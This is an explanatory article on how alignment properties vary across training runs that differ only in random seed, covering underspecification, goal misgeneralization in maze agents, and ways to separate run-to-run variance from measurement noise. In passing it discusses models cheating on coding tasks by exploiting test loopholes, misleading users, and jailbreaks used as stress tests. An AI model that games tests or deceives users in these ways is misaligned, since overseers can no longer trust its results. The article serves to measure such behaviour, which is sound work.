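# How much alignment varies between training runs, and whether to report it with the tools of ensemble forecasting

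## What a random seed changes, and what an evaluation of one model can tell

Training a language model twice on the same data with the same settings generally produces two different models. Training involves many random choices, made by generators that start from a number called the random seed. Two models that differ only in the seed can do equally well on ordinary tests and still differ in how often they help with a dangerous request, mislead a user or cheat on a task. Researchers call this underspecification because the training procedure and the ordinary tests don't fully determine the model's behaviour.

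How large are such differences in safety-relevant behaviour, and how should developers report them? Weather forecasters deal with a similar problem by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and they have tests for whether the ensemble's spread is reliable. It is an open question whether those tests suit AI models.

### How developers make a language model

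A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, of which there are often billions. To train the model, a program feeds it a small batch of examples, works out how to change each weight to improve the result on that batch, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch.

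Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. It then went through a shorter midtraining stage on 100 billion tokens that the team picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a stage with long documents. These three stages took about 47 days, most of that time on 1,024 GPUs.

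The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. For example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but in example conversations with good answers. In preference optimization, a person or another AI model marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the weights to make responses like the better one more likely and responses like the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several of its own attempts at a task, a checking program or a second model gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training shifts the weights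 to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The last two methods overlap, since the reward can come from a model of human preferences.

Much of the behavior that makes people call a model safe comes from post-training. For instance, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) added safety examples during supervised fine-tuning when they trained the models for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

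A *recipe* is everything in this process that the developers fix on purpose: the data, the network's architecture, the objective, the training stages and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment. A *training run* is one execution of a training procedure from start to finish. A *checkpoint* is the model's weights, saved at one point in a run, and training programs save checkpoints at regular intervals. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) took a small Olmo 2 model from midtraining through reinforcement learning, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in the first stage and every 200 steps in the last. Of the three, only a checkpoint can answer a prompt, so an evaluation always tests a checkpoint.

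### What chance decides at each stage

Before pretraining starts, the program draws the model's initial weights at random. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, and drew the starting weights from a truncated bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The program also shuffles the training data. Order matters because each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous batch, so the same documents in a different order produce a different sequence of weights.

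Some training recipes add dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training to keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists dropout among the sources of randomness in neural networks. Chang and colleagues switched it off, so their pretraining seed controlled only the initial weights and the data order.

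Supervised fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so little is left to initialize at random, and the seed mainly determines the order of the examples. In the post-training that Chang and colleagues ran, the seed determined only that order, for both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Preference optimization can involve more randomness when developers build the response pairs from the model's own samples, as in the open post-training recipe Tülu 3.

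Chance matters more in reinforcement learning because it decides part of what the model learns from, as well as the order in which it learns. The model trains on its own responses, which it samples one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a single different token changes the context for everything after it, so the rest of the response can change too. Suppose a coding task has a loophole that lets the model pass the checks without solving the problem. If the model happens to find it early in one run, the reward makes the trick more likely next time, and later training can build on it. If no attempt in another run finds the loophole, the trick is not reinforced.

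Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "seed". *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used two seeds, one for the initial weights and one for the data order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, the training code passed the seed to the initial weights and to dropout but failed to pass it to the shuffling, so all three runs in each group read the data in the same order. The paper rightly discloses this, because a reader who sees "three seeds" would otherwise assume that the data order had varied too.

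"Another run" is also ambiguous, because developers can repeat everything from pretraining onward or keep one base model and repeat only the post-training. Repeating post-training alone usually costs much less. Post-training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 9 days, including time spent trying out several settings, compared with 47 days for the base model. For the largest models, repeating everything is close to unaffordable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

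### Why the same seed can give a different run

A developer who repeats a run with the same seed, data and code often gets a different model because of how computers add numbers.

A computer rounds each number to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it returns 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it first subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A GPU splits long sums among many cores that work at the same time. In some operations, each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, and the order in which the cores finish can vary from one execution to the next.

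Most operations in a language model avoid this. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the common exception is the backward pass through attention, which only training needs. Attention is the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, and the backward pass calculates how the weights should change. Fast versions of this step let the order of addition vary. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) point out that this kind of randomness has no seed, so developers can only switch it off. Doing so made operations about 15% slower in the library that Summers and Dinneen tested.

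Small differences between training runs grow, because each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced. Summers and Dinneen showed this by changing one starting weight of a small image classifier by the least amount the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. With everything else equal, training still produced a different model. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes an experiment that fixed every source of randomness the researchers could control. Runs on CPUs then repeated exactly, but on GPUs the weights drifted apart within 100 steps.

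The effect has even hidden a labelling mistake. PolyPythias is a public collection of small language models trained with various seeds, and three of them were labelled as having different initial weights from the original model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the three had the same initial weights and data order as the original. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on the data in a different order.

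A training run can be repeated exactly with enough engineering. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the whole training system of its V4 model deterministic down to the last bit. This helps with finding bugs and auditing, but it doesn't show how typical the model is, because repeating a run with the same seed gives the same checkpoint, and other seeds would have given different ones.

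### Two questions behind a safety score

An *alignment property* is a measurable behaviour that bears on safety, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests. To measure this, Chang and colleagues collect 20 responses to each harmful prompt, have a second AI model judge which are refusals, and calculate the share of coherent responses that are not. If all 20 responses are coherent and 15 are refusals, the non-refusal rate on that prompt is 25%. Other measures are also shares, such as the share of conversations in which a model says something that contradicts its own notes, or the share of programming tasks in which it passes the tests by exploiting a flaw in them.

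A score of this kind can answer the question "How does this checkpoint behave?" People also read it as an answer to another question, "How do models made by this recipe behave?" Sellam and colleagues draw this line between an artifact, the particular model in hand, and the procedure that produced it. In their notation $L(s)$ is the true score of the model from seed $s$, the score it would get with unlimited test examples, and $\theta$ is the average of $L$ over all seeds. (Since one seed can give several models, the average should strictly cover everything that chance decides.) A real test has a limited number of prompts and yields an estimate $\hat L(s)$. Its distance from the recipe's average has two parts:

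$$\hat L(s) - \theta = \big[\hat L(s) - L(s)\big] + \big[L(s) - \theta\big]$$

More prompts shrink the first bracket. They do nothing to the second, which is the distance between this run and the average run.

In an invented example, a company trains one model and sends it 10,000 harmful requests, and the model answers 200 of them, a rate of 2.0%. If the requests are independent, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, and the company reports a 95% interval from 1.7% to 2.3%. That interval describes this checkpoint very well. The company then runs the same recipe four more times with new seeds, and the new checkpoints answer 1%, 3%, 6% and 9% of the requests, all outside the interval. The five runs average 4.2% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, more than twenty times the standard error for the first checkpoint. Testing the first checkpoint on a million requests would have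 produced a much narrower interval around 2%, but would not have shown that another seed could produce a rate of 9%.

Two checkpoints that both answer 2% of harmful requests may still answer different ones. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, therefore measure both how much the overall score varies across fine-tuning runs and how often the models give the same answer to the same item.

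A company that will deploy one checkpoint mostly needs to know how that checkpoint behaves. But a researcher who writes that a new training method makes models more honest is making a claim about a training recipe. A developer also relies on a claim about a recipe when they test small models to decide how to train a large one, or when they retrain a model after fixing a bug and assume that the old safety results still hold.

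The two questions become hard to separate when developers choose among runs. Lambert describes training a final model as a search in which teams vary settings and seeds and keep the strongest result. He adds that more testing can average out the noise in an evaluation, whereas a lucky training run is a real gain for the team that keeps it. A checkpoint chosen this way is no longer a random draw from the recipe. If the team chose it for its mathematics and coding scores, it got whatever alignment properties came with them, good or bad. Strictly speaking, this selection is part of the recipe, so anyone who wants to know how models from such a recipe behave would have to repeatedly train several models, keep the best and test it.

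## Underspecification: why equal test scores leave behaviour undetermined

Two runs of the same recipe can get the same test score because many different settings of the weights would produce it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defined underspecification in these terms and looked for its effects in image recognition, medicine and language. The models in that paper and in most of the studies that followed are small and old by the standards of 2026, but the worry about alignment and random seeds comes from this work.

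### The set of equally good models

The definition starts with a function class $\mathcal{F}$, which contains every function that the network could compute with some setting of its weights. The training data come from a distribution $P$. The predictive risk of a function $f$ is its average loss on fresh examples from $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ is the correct answer, and the loss $\ell$ penalizes the gap between $f(X)$ and $Y$. Training searches for a function with low risk. Developers then estimate that risk on held-out data, examples from $P$ kept out of training.

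Usually many functions come so close to the lowest possible risk that this check can't separate them. They form the near-optimal set $\mathcal{F}^*$. For some small tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

A training run returns one member of this set. If the set contains many distinct functions, the pipeline is underspecified. This is harmless as long as the functions all behave alike wherever people use them. When they don't, arbitrary details such as the seed determine which behaviour the developers get, rather than anything they asked for.

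In the journal version of the paper, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model. Validation includes the tests that a model has to pass before the developers accept it, so developers can shrink the set of acceptable models without changing the training by adding a test and rejecting the models that fail.

A model with two weights can show why the seed matters. Suppose a filter gives each request a score $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and refuses the request if the score is above 0.5. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the request names a dangerous chemical, and $x_2$ is 1 if the writer says they want to hurt someone; each is 0 otherwise. The training data contain only two kinds of example: harmful requests with both features, (1, 1), which should score 1, and harmless requests with neither, (0, 0), which should score 0.

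The harmless examples don't constrain the weights, since any weights give them a score of 0. The harmful ones require only that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both satisfy this, so both filters are perfect on the training data and on any held-out data of the same kind. But when a chemistry teacher asks how to store chlorine safely, which is the input (1, 0), the first filter gives it a score of 0.8 and refuses, while the second gives it 0.2 and answers.

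The random starting weights determine which of these filters a run learns. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example, the data constrain only the sum of the weights, and each step of ordinary gradient training changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings the sum to 1 but leaves the difference $w_1 - w_2$ at its starting value. A run that starts at (0.4, −0.2) has a difference of 0.6, so it ends at (0.8, 0.2). A run that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

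A billion more examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two filters, because both would still be perfect on all of them. But if the training data included one example of the missing kind, a harmless request with the input (1, 0) and a target of 0, the only perfect solution would be $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$.

The problem also arises outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with the standard epidemic model, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and recover at a rate $\gamma$. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate $\beta - \gamma$, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $\gamma = 0.4$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected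 at the peak, while the second predicts 6%. A fitting program could return either pair, depending on where it starts its search.

### When every run fails alike

Models can also misbehave because the training data favour the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, caused by a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where people use the model.

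The request filter can illustrate this too. Suppose the labellers marked every request that names a dangerous chemical as harmful, including the teacher's. The training data now contain the input (1, 0) with a target of 1, so the only weights that fit perfectly are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. Every seed produces a filter that refuses the teacher. A filter that answered the teacher would do worse on held-out data, which contain the same labelling mistake. To fix this, the developers have to change the data and accept a lower score on their old test. In the underspecified case, they could have had the better filter with no loss in score.

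Developers can't tell from one misbehaving model which of these problems they have, but they can find out by retraining it with new seeds. If the new runs get the same held-out score but behave clearly differently elsewhere, then the training data and the ordinary tests did not determine that behaviour. If every run misbehaves in the same way, a structural cause becomes more likely.

It's only more likely, because runs can also agree when the data don't determine the behaviour. If every run of the request filter starts from (0, 0), every run ends at (0.5, 0.5), even though the data are as ambiguous as before. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found something similar in real networks. They built a classification task in which a rule based on counting and a rule based on hierarchical structure both fit the training data. LSTMs, an older type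 of network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Among 270 transformers, the type behind current language models, the rule varied with the seed and with hyperparameters such as the network's depth.

So variation between runs is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is weak evidence against it. Agreement between seeds shows that a behaviour is reproducible under that recipe, but not that the training data are responsible for it, so the behaviour may change when the developers change the architecture or the hyperparameters.

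### Three kinds of stress test

Held-out data can't separate the functions in the near-optimal set, because the set is defined as those that do equally well on such data. To distinguish them, developers need stress tests, which evaluate behaviour that the held-out data leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test.

A *stratified* test splits the existing test data into groups and scores each group separately, which can reveal differences that an average doesn't show. For example, suppose a tenth of the photographs in a skin-disease test show darker skin. A classifier that is right on 62% of those photographs and 82% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 80%, the same as a classifier that is right on 80% of both groups.

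A *shifted* test measures the risk $R_{P'}(f)$ on a distribution $P'$ that differs from $P$ in a known way. The test data might be blurred photographs, or scans from a camera that wasn't used to collect the training data.

A *contrastive* test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes. A tester might replace "he" with "she" in a sentence about a doctor. The test can work even when nobody knows the right answer for either version, as long as the change clearly shouldn't matter.

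Alignment evaluations can take the same forms. A developer runs a stratified test by reporting refusal rates separately for each language, and a shifted test by rewriting harmful requests as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. For a contrastive test, the developer can ask a model the same question with different political opinions in the user's introduction, to see whether it tells people what they want to hear.

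### What happened when researchers changed the seed

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarizes one of the experiments, in which the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. The 50 models were nearly equal in accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, a set of the same photographs with blur, pixelation and other damage added. For some kinds of damage, accuracy varied between runs by orders of magnitude more than it had on the clean photographs. The team could not simply pick the most robust model, because a model's accuracy on one kind of damage was a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

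Thirty copies of BiT, a larger classifier, showed a similar pattern. All started from the same model, pretrained on 300 million images, and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. So neither a large, diverse pretraining set nor sharing most of the training removed the problem.

Part of the spread in any such experiment is measurement noise, because a test set contains a limited number of images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 smaller ImageNet classifiers and estimated how much their accuracy would vary with unlimited test sets. On photographs like the training data, the standard deviation between runs was 0.034 percentage points, so the runs had almost identical true accuracy. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings instead of photographs, it was 0.257 points.

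Jordan's result supports the theory, since the real differences between runs are over seven times as large on data unlike the training set. But they are still small, which is a reason not to expect too much from the theory. The standard deviation is a quarter of a point, and Jordan estimates it would take about 50 runs to find two that differ by more than one point on the sketches. Jordan doesn't know why the differences grow when the data shift. The near-optimal set explains why they can grow, but it doesn't predict by how much.

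The medical experiments used fewer runs. Ten models learned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and their performance varied more on images from a new type of camera than their ordinary test results would suggest. Ten other models learned to recognize skin conditions. Their overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but their accuracy for particular skin types varied. D'Amour and colleagues also found that 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from health records differed in how much they relied on signs of the patient's condition versus traces of how the hospital operates.

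These results deserve less weight than those for ImageNet. Ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. Each skin type also has fewer photographs than the full test set, so scores on it would vary more by chance even if the models were equally good. Laypeople assigned the skin types by looking at photographs, and D'Amour and Heller note that some labels may be wrong.

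McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The resulting models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary examples, but from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs in which the subject and object trade places (for example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor").

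A model that scores zero on these pairs, which is worse than random guessing, must be treating the second sentence as if it followed from the first every time. It could do this by ignoring word order and checking only whether the two sentences contain the same words. If that shortcut works well enough on ordinary examples, a model that uses it can score nearly the same on them as a model that pays some attention to word order. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many possible stopping points, that a network with few built-in biases is no more likely to reach one than another, and that networks with stronger biases might vary less between runs. The LSTMs in the experiment by Li and colleagues fit this suggestion.

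### A gender bias that depends on the pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, whereas D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining of BERT, with five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning runs from each. They found that some models relied more than others on associations between gender and occupation. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 BERT models for *The MultiBERTs*, which allowed a more thorough study of this bias.

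The task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to, in sentences about 60 occupations. A sentence might mention a nurse and a visitor and then say that "she" will be back soon. For each pretrained model, Sellam and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it five times, with different seeds. They measured both accuracy and bias. To measure bias, they calculated how much the pronoun's gender influenced the model's answer for each occupation, then correlated this with the occupation's gender balance in US labour statistics. A correlation near 0 means that the model's answers don't follow occupational stereotypes, and one near 1 means that they follow them closely.

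Accuracy hardly depended on the pretraining seed, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2. The bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

The small classifiers might have caused some of that range, since they had random seeds of their own. To check this, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each pretrained model. The averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. To estimate the spread if the pretraining seed made no difference, they repeatedly drew five scores at random from the whole pool and averaged those. These averages had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the observed variance was nearly five times the estimate.

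They also took five of the pretrained models and trained 25 classifiers on each. Four of the five moved closer together, which suggests that some of the earlier differences between them had been noise. The model from seed 1 stayed apart, with an average correlation of 0.571 against 0.368 for seed 0 (p = 0.009 for the difference). That p-value probably overstates the evidence a little, because the model singled out for comparison already stood out on the chart. The comparison of 0.11 with 0.05 doesn't have this weakness, since it uses all 25 models.

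A difference of 0.203 is large enough to mislead a researcher. Sellam and colleagues also tested reducing the bias by continuing pretraining on text with pronoun genders swapped at random. Across the 25 models, this method lowered the correlation by 0.162 on average, less than the gap between seed 0 and seed 1. Someone who applied the method to a model like seed 1 and compared the result with an untreated model like seed 0 could easily conclude that the method does nothing or makes the bias worse. Sellam and colleagues avoided this by comparing each model with its own treated version.

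The same paper shows that pretraining seeds also matter for the sentence task. On ordinary examples, two models from different pretraining seeds gave the same answer 90.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. On the difficult examples where the second sentence doesn't follow, agreement was 81.9% for different pretraining seeds and 88.3% for the same seed.

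### Agents that learned different goals

All these models label images or text. Agents, which choose actions, can fail in a more worrying way that researchers call goal misgeneralization. The agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

In a well-known experiment from 2022, researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. They then put the agents in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agents went for the gem, so they seemed to have learned to seek the colour and not the shape. This happened with every seed the researchers tried.

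In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified the maze, which cut the training time for one agent from 40 GPU hours to about 40 GPU minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents. In each experiment they changed only the seed, but the seed determined both an agent's starting weights and the mazes it trained on.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured ability and preference separately. For ability, they counted the steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 on average, while an agent that moved at random needed 96. For preference, they tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes and counted how often it reached one object before the other. An agent with a firm preference sometimes walks over the other object on its way. This happened about 20% of the time when the other object was invisible, so they treated 80% as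 a full preference.

The first 100 agents mostly chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment, though a few had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line while others still went for the gem, and most were as capable as before. A developer who had tested only with the red line would have seen near agreement and could have missed how much the agents differed.

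The agents' apparent preference for a shape was largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The agents receive each image as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at either. A green line has no red in it, so an agent relying on red will go to the yellow gem, while an agent relying on green can still find the line. In agents trained on black backgrounds, the choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variance in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

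That account is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, and expected them to agree because there was only one colour channel to use. But the agents split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

They also searched for unusual agents. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each one with 11 pairs of objects. Agent 439 was the only one of the 512 that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

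A search through so many measurements will always turn up something odd. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Agent 439, because its strong preference across 1,000 mazes is far outside the measurement noise. A developer who had trained even a hundred agents would probably never have seen one like it. Still, these are tiny networks in a 5-by-5 maze, and the researchers suggest that the maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully.

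### What this implies for alignment

Language-model assistants can have the same problem. Post-training and the tests developers use to accept a model each cover a small part of what users will ask for. If a company retrains an assistant with a new seed and gets the same mathematics and coding scores, those scores are poor evidence that the new model is equally honest or refuses the same requests. The company has to test those properties again on the new checkpoint.

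The early experiments show that models with equal test scores can behave differently, and that this happens in many kinds of model. They don't show how much alignment properties vary in current models. D'Amour and colleagues aimed to detect underspecification, not to measure its full extent. Researchers in this field also tend to choose stress tests where they expect models to differ, so the published examples are probably more striking than typical behaviour. Even among these examples, the size of the effect varies from a quarter of a percentage point on ImageNet-Sketch to a range of 66 points on McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs.

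Today's training recipes may also determine some behaviours more tightly than BERT's did. Developers now train models directly on examples of refusing harmful requests, which works like adding the chemistry teacher's question to the filter's training data. This should make runs more alike on requests similar to the examples, but it may do much less for a new kind of jailbreak, or for a long programming task in which the model could cheat. Reinforcement learning could make runs differ more, because runs that happen to find different tricks then learn from different experience.

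Researchers have since looked for differences between seeds in reward models and in families of pretrained language models, which are closer to what companies deploy. To learn anything about alignment from such comparisons, they have to work out how much of the difference in scores would appear if they tested the same checkpoint twice.

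## Separating differences between runs from measurement noise

If two checkpoints from one recipe break a rule in 2% and 4% of their responses, the second may be the worse model, or it may have been tested on harder prompts, or the gap may be due to chance in sampling. To find out, an evaluator can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from checkpoints, prompts and sampling. Researchers who study exams and ratings have long used this method to separate differences between people from differences between questions and graders.

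### The parts of a score

Suppose several runs of one recipe answer the same prompts, several times each. Let $y_{sir}$ be 1 if run $s$ breaks the rule in its $r$-th response to prompt $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, writes outcomes of this kind as a sum:

$$y_{sir} = \mu + a_s + b_i + (ab)_{si} + e_{sir}$$

- $\mu$ is the average rate over all runs and all prompts.
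- $a_s$ is the run effect, which is how far run $s$ lies from the average run.
- $b_i$ is the prompt effect. Some prompts tempt every run.
- $(ab)_{si}$ is the run-by-prompt interaction. One run may give in to requests framed as fiction, while another gives in to requests framed as school work.
- $e_{sir}$ is response sampling, the luck of which tokens the model happened to draw.

Each part has its own variance, and the *between-run variance* is the variance of $a_s$, written $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$. The law of total variance connects it to the scores that evaluators see. For any grouping of the data, the total variance equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within groups. If $\bar y_s$ is the score of run $s$, then grouping by run gives

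$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_s) = \underbrace{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}_{\text{true scores differ}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_s \mid s)\big]}_{\text{measurement noise}}$$

The spread of measured scores is therefore always larger, on average, than the spread of true scores. Applying the same law again inside each run, with responses grouped by prompt, splits the noise into its own parts. An average of $n$ independent quantities has $1/n$ of the variance of one, so with $S$ runs, $P$ shared prompts and $R$ responses to each prompt, the variance of the overall average is

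$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{prompt}}}{SP} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{SPR}$$

The denominators determine which kind of extra data helps:

| Source of variation | More responses per prompt | More prompts | More runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | no effect | no effect | shrinks |
| Prompt | no effect | shrinks | no effect |
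| Run-by-prompt interaction | no effect | shrinks | shrinks |
| Response sampling | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks |

The prompt term matters for claims about prompts outside the test. It cancels when an evaluator compares runs on the same prompts, because a hard prompt raises every run's score equally.

Reveron-Fonseca measured these terms for small agents that learn to fetch a red ball in a grid world, with maps serving as the equivalent of prompts. He trained 30 agents with a memory and 30 without, and tested each on 64 maps. He calculated that he would need 21 seeds to estimate the gap between the two kinds of agent to within 5 percentage points on those maps. He would need 178 seeds to estimate it as precisely for new maps, because the gap varies from map to map. Adding maps would achieve that precision much more efficiently than adding seeds.

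The run-by-prompt interaction is easy to mistake for a difference between runs. Even if every run has the same true rate, each will do better on some prompts than on others, and a limited test will by chance include more of one run's weak prompts than another's. Jordan found this in image classifiers, which have no response sampling because they always give the same answer to the same image. After full training, the variance in accuracy between runs on the actual test set was 20 times the estimated variance with unlimited test images. Retesting these classifiers on the same images would have reproduced every score exactly, so repeatable scores alone can't show that one run is better in general.

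The judge that decides whether a response broke the rule is often another source of error in language model scores. If a judge model sometimes changes its verdict on the same response, the error acts like response sampling and averages out. If it always misses a certain kind of violation, every score is off and more data won't help. The worst case for comparing seeds is a judge whose mistakes depend on the run. For example, if one seed produces a model that apologizes before it complies, a judge that mistakes apologies for refusals would make a difference in style look like a difference in safety. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists model-specific bias among the problems with current judges. Evaluators can check for it by having people label a sample of responses from every run.

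### An example with four runs

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains four models with the same recipe and collects 1,000 responses from each, using a new prompt for every response. Across the four runs, 2%, 3%, 9% and 4% of responses break a rule.

The mean is 4.5%. The deviations from it are −2.5, −1.5, 4.5 and −0.5 points, and their squares add up to 29. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 9.67, so the standard deviation across runs is 3.1 points.

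Some of that is noise. A run with true rate $p$, tested on $n$ independent responses, has a noise variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Because every response has its own prompt, this formula covers the luck of the prompts as well as the luck of sampling. Averaged over the four runs it comes to 0.42, or a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. The between-run variance is what remains:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = 9.67 - 0.42 = 9.25, \qquad \hat\sigma_{\text{run}} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

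Nearly all of the spread is real in this case. The observed variance is about 23 times what noise alone would produce.

The standard error of the recipe's mean is $3.1/\sqrt{4}$, or about 1.6 points. A developer who pooled all 4,000 responses as if they came from one model would calculate $\sqrt{0.045 \times 0.955/4000}$, or 0.33 points. That is a reasonable standard error for the average rate of these four checkpoints, but it is almost five times too small for the recipe's mean, because the 4,000 responses come from only four runs and so include only four samples of the variation due to the seed.

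Collecting 10,000 responses from each run would lower the standard error only from 1.6 to about 1.5 points. Spreading the original 4,000 responses over eight runs, 500 from each, would lower it to about 1.1.

The conclusion depends on the number of responses. If the same four percentages came from 100 responses each, noise would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and four identical models would show a spread this large roughly 8% of the time. The best estimate of the between-run standard deviation would drop to 2.3 points, and the developer couldn't be confident that the runs differ at all.

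The responses also have to be independent. Suppose a model always breaks the rule on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. Ten responses to the same prompt then give no more information than one, so 1,000 responses, ten to each of 100 prompts, should count as only 100. An evaluator who puts 1,000 into the formula will underestimate the noise and report too large a difference between runs.

Four runs also give a poor estimate of the spread itself. If true rates followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 3.1 would run from about 1.8 to 11.6 points. Researchers often have even fewer runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines tests of a tool for interpreting the inside of neural networks, used three training seeds for each version of the tool. It describes three as the minimum for splitting variance in this way and warns that the resulting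 shares are imprecise. Still, its results show a problem with using one seed, since the same version scored best with all three seeds on only 9 of the 34 measures.

### What ordinary error bars cover

Most published error bars describe one checkpoint. Beyer and colleagues give a typical calculation for safety tests, which often have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. This assumes the model always gives the same response to a given prompt, so the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Including the variation from response sampling and retraining would widen it.

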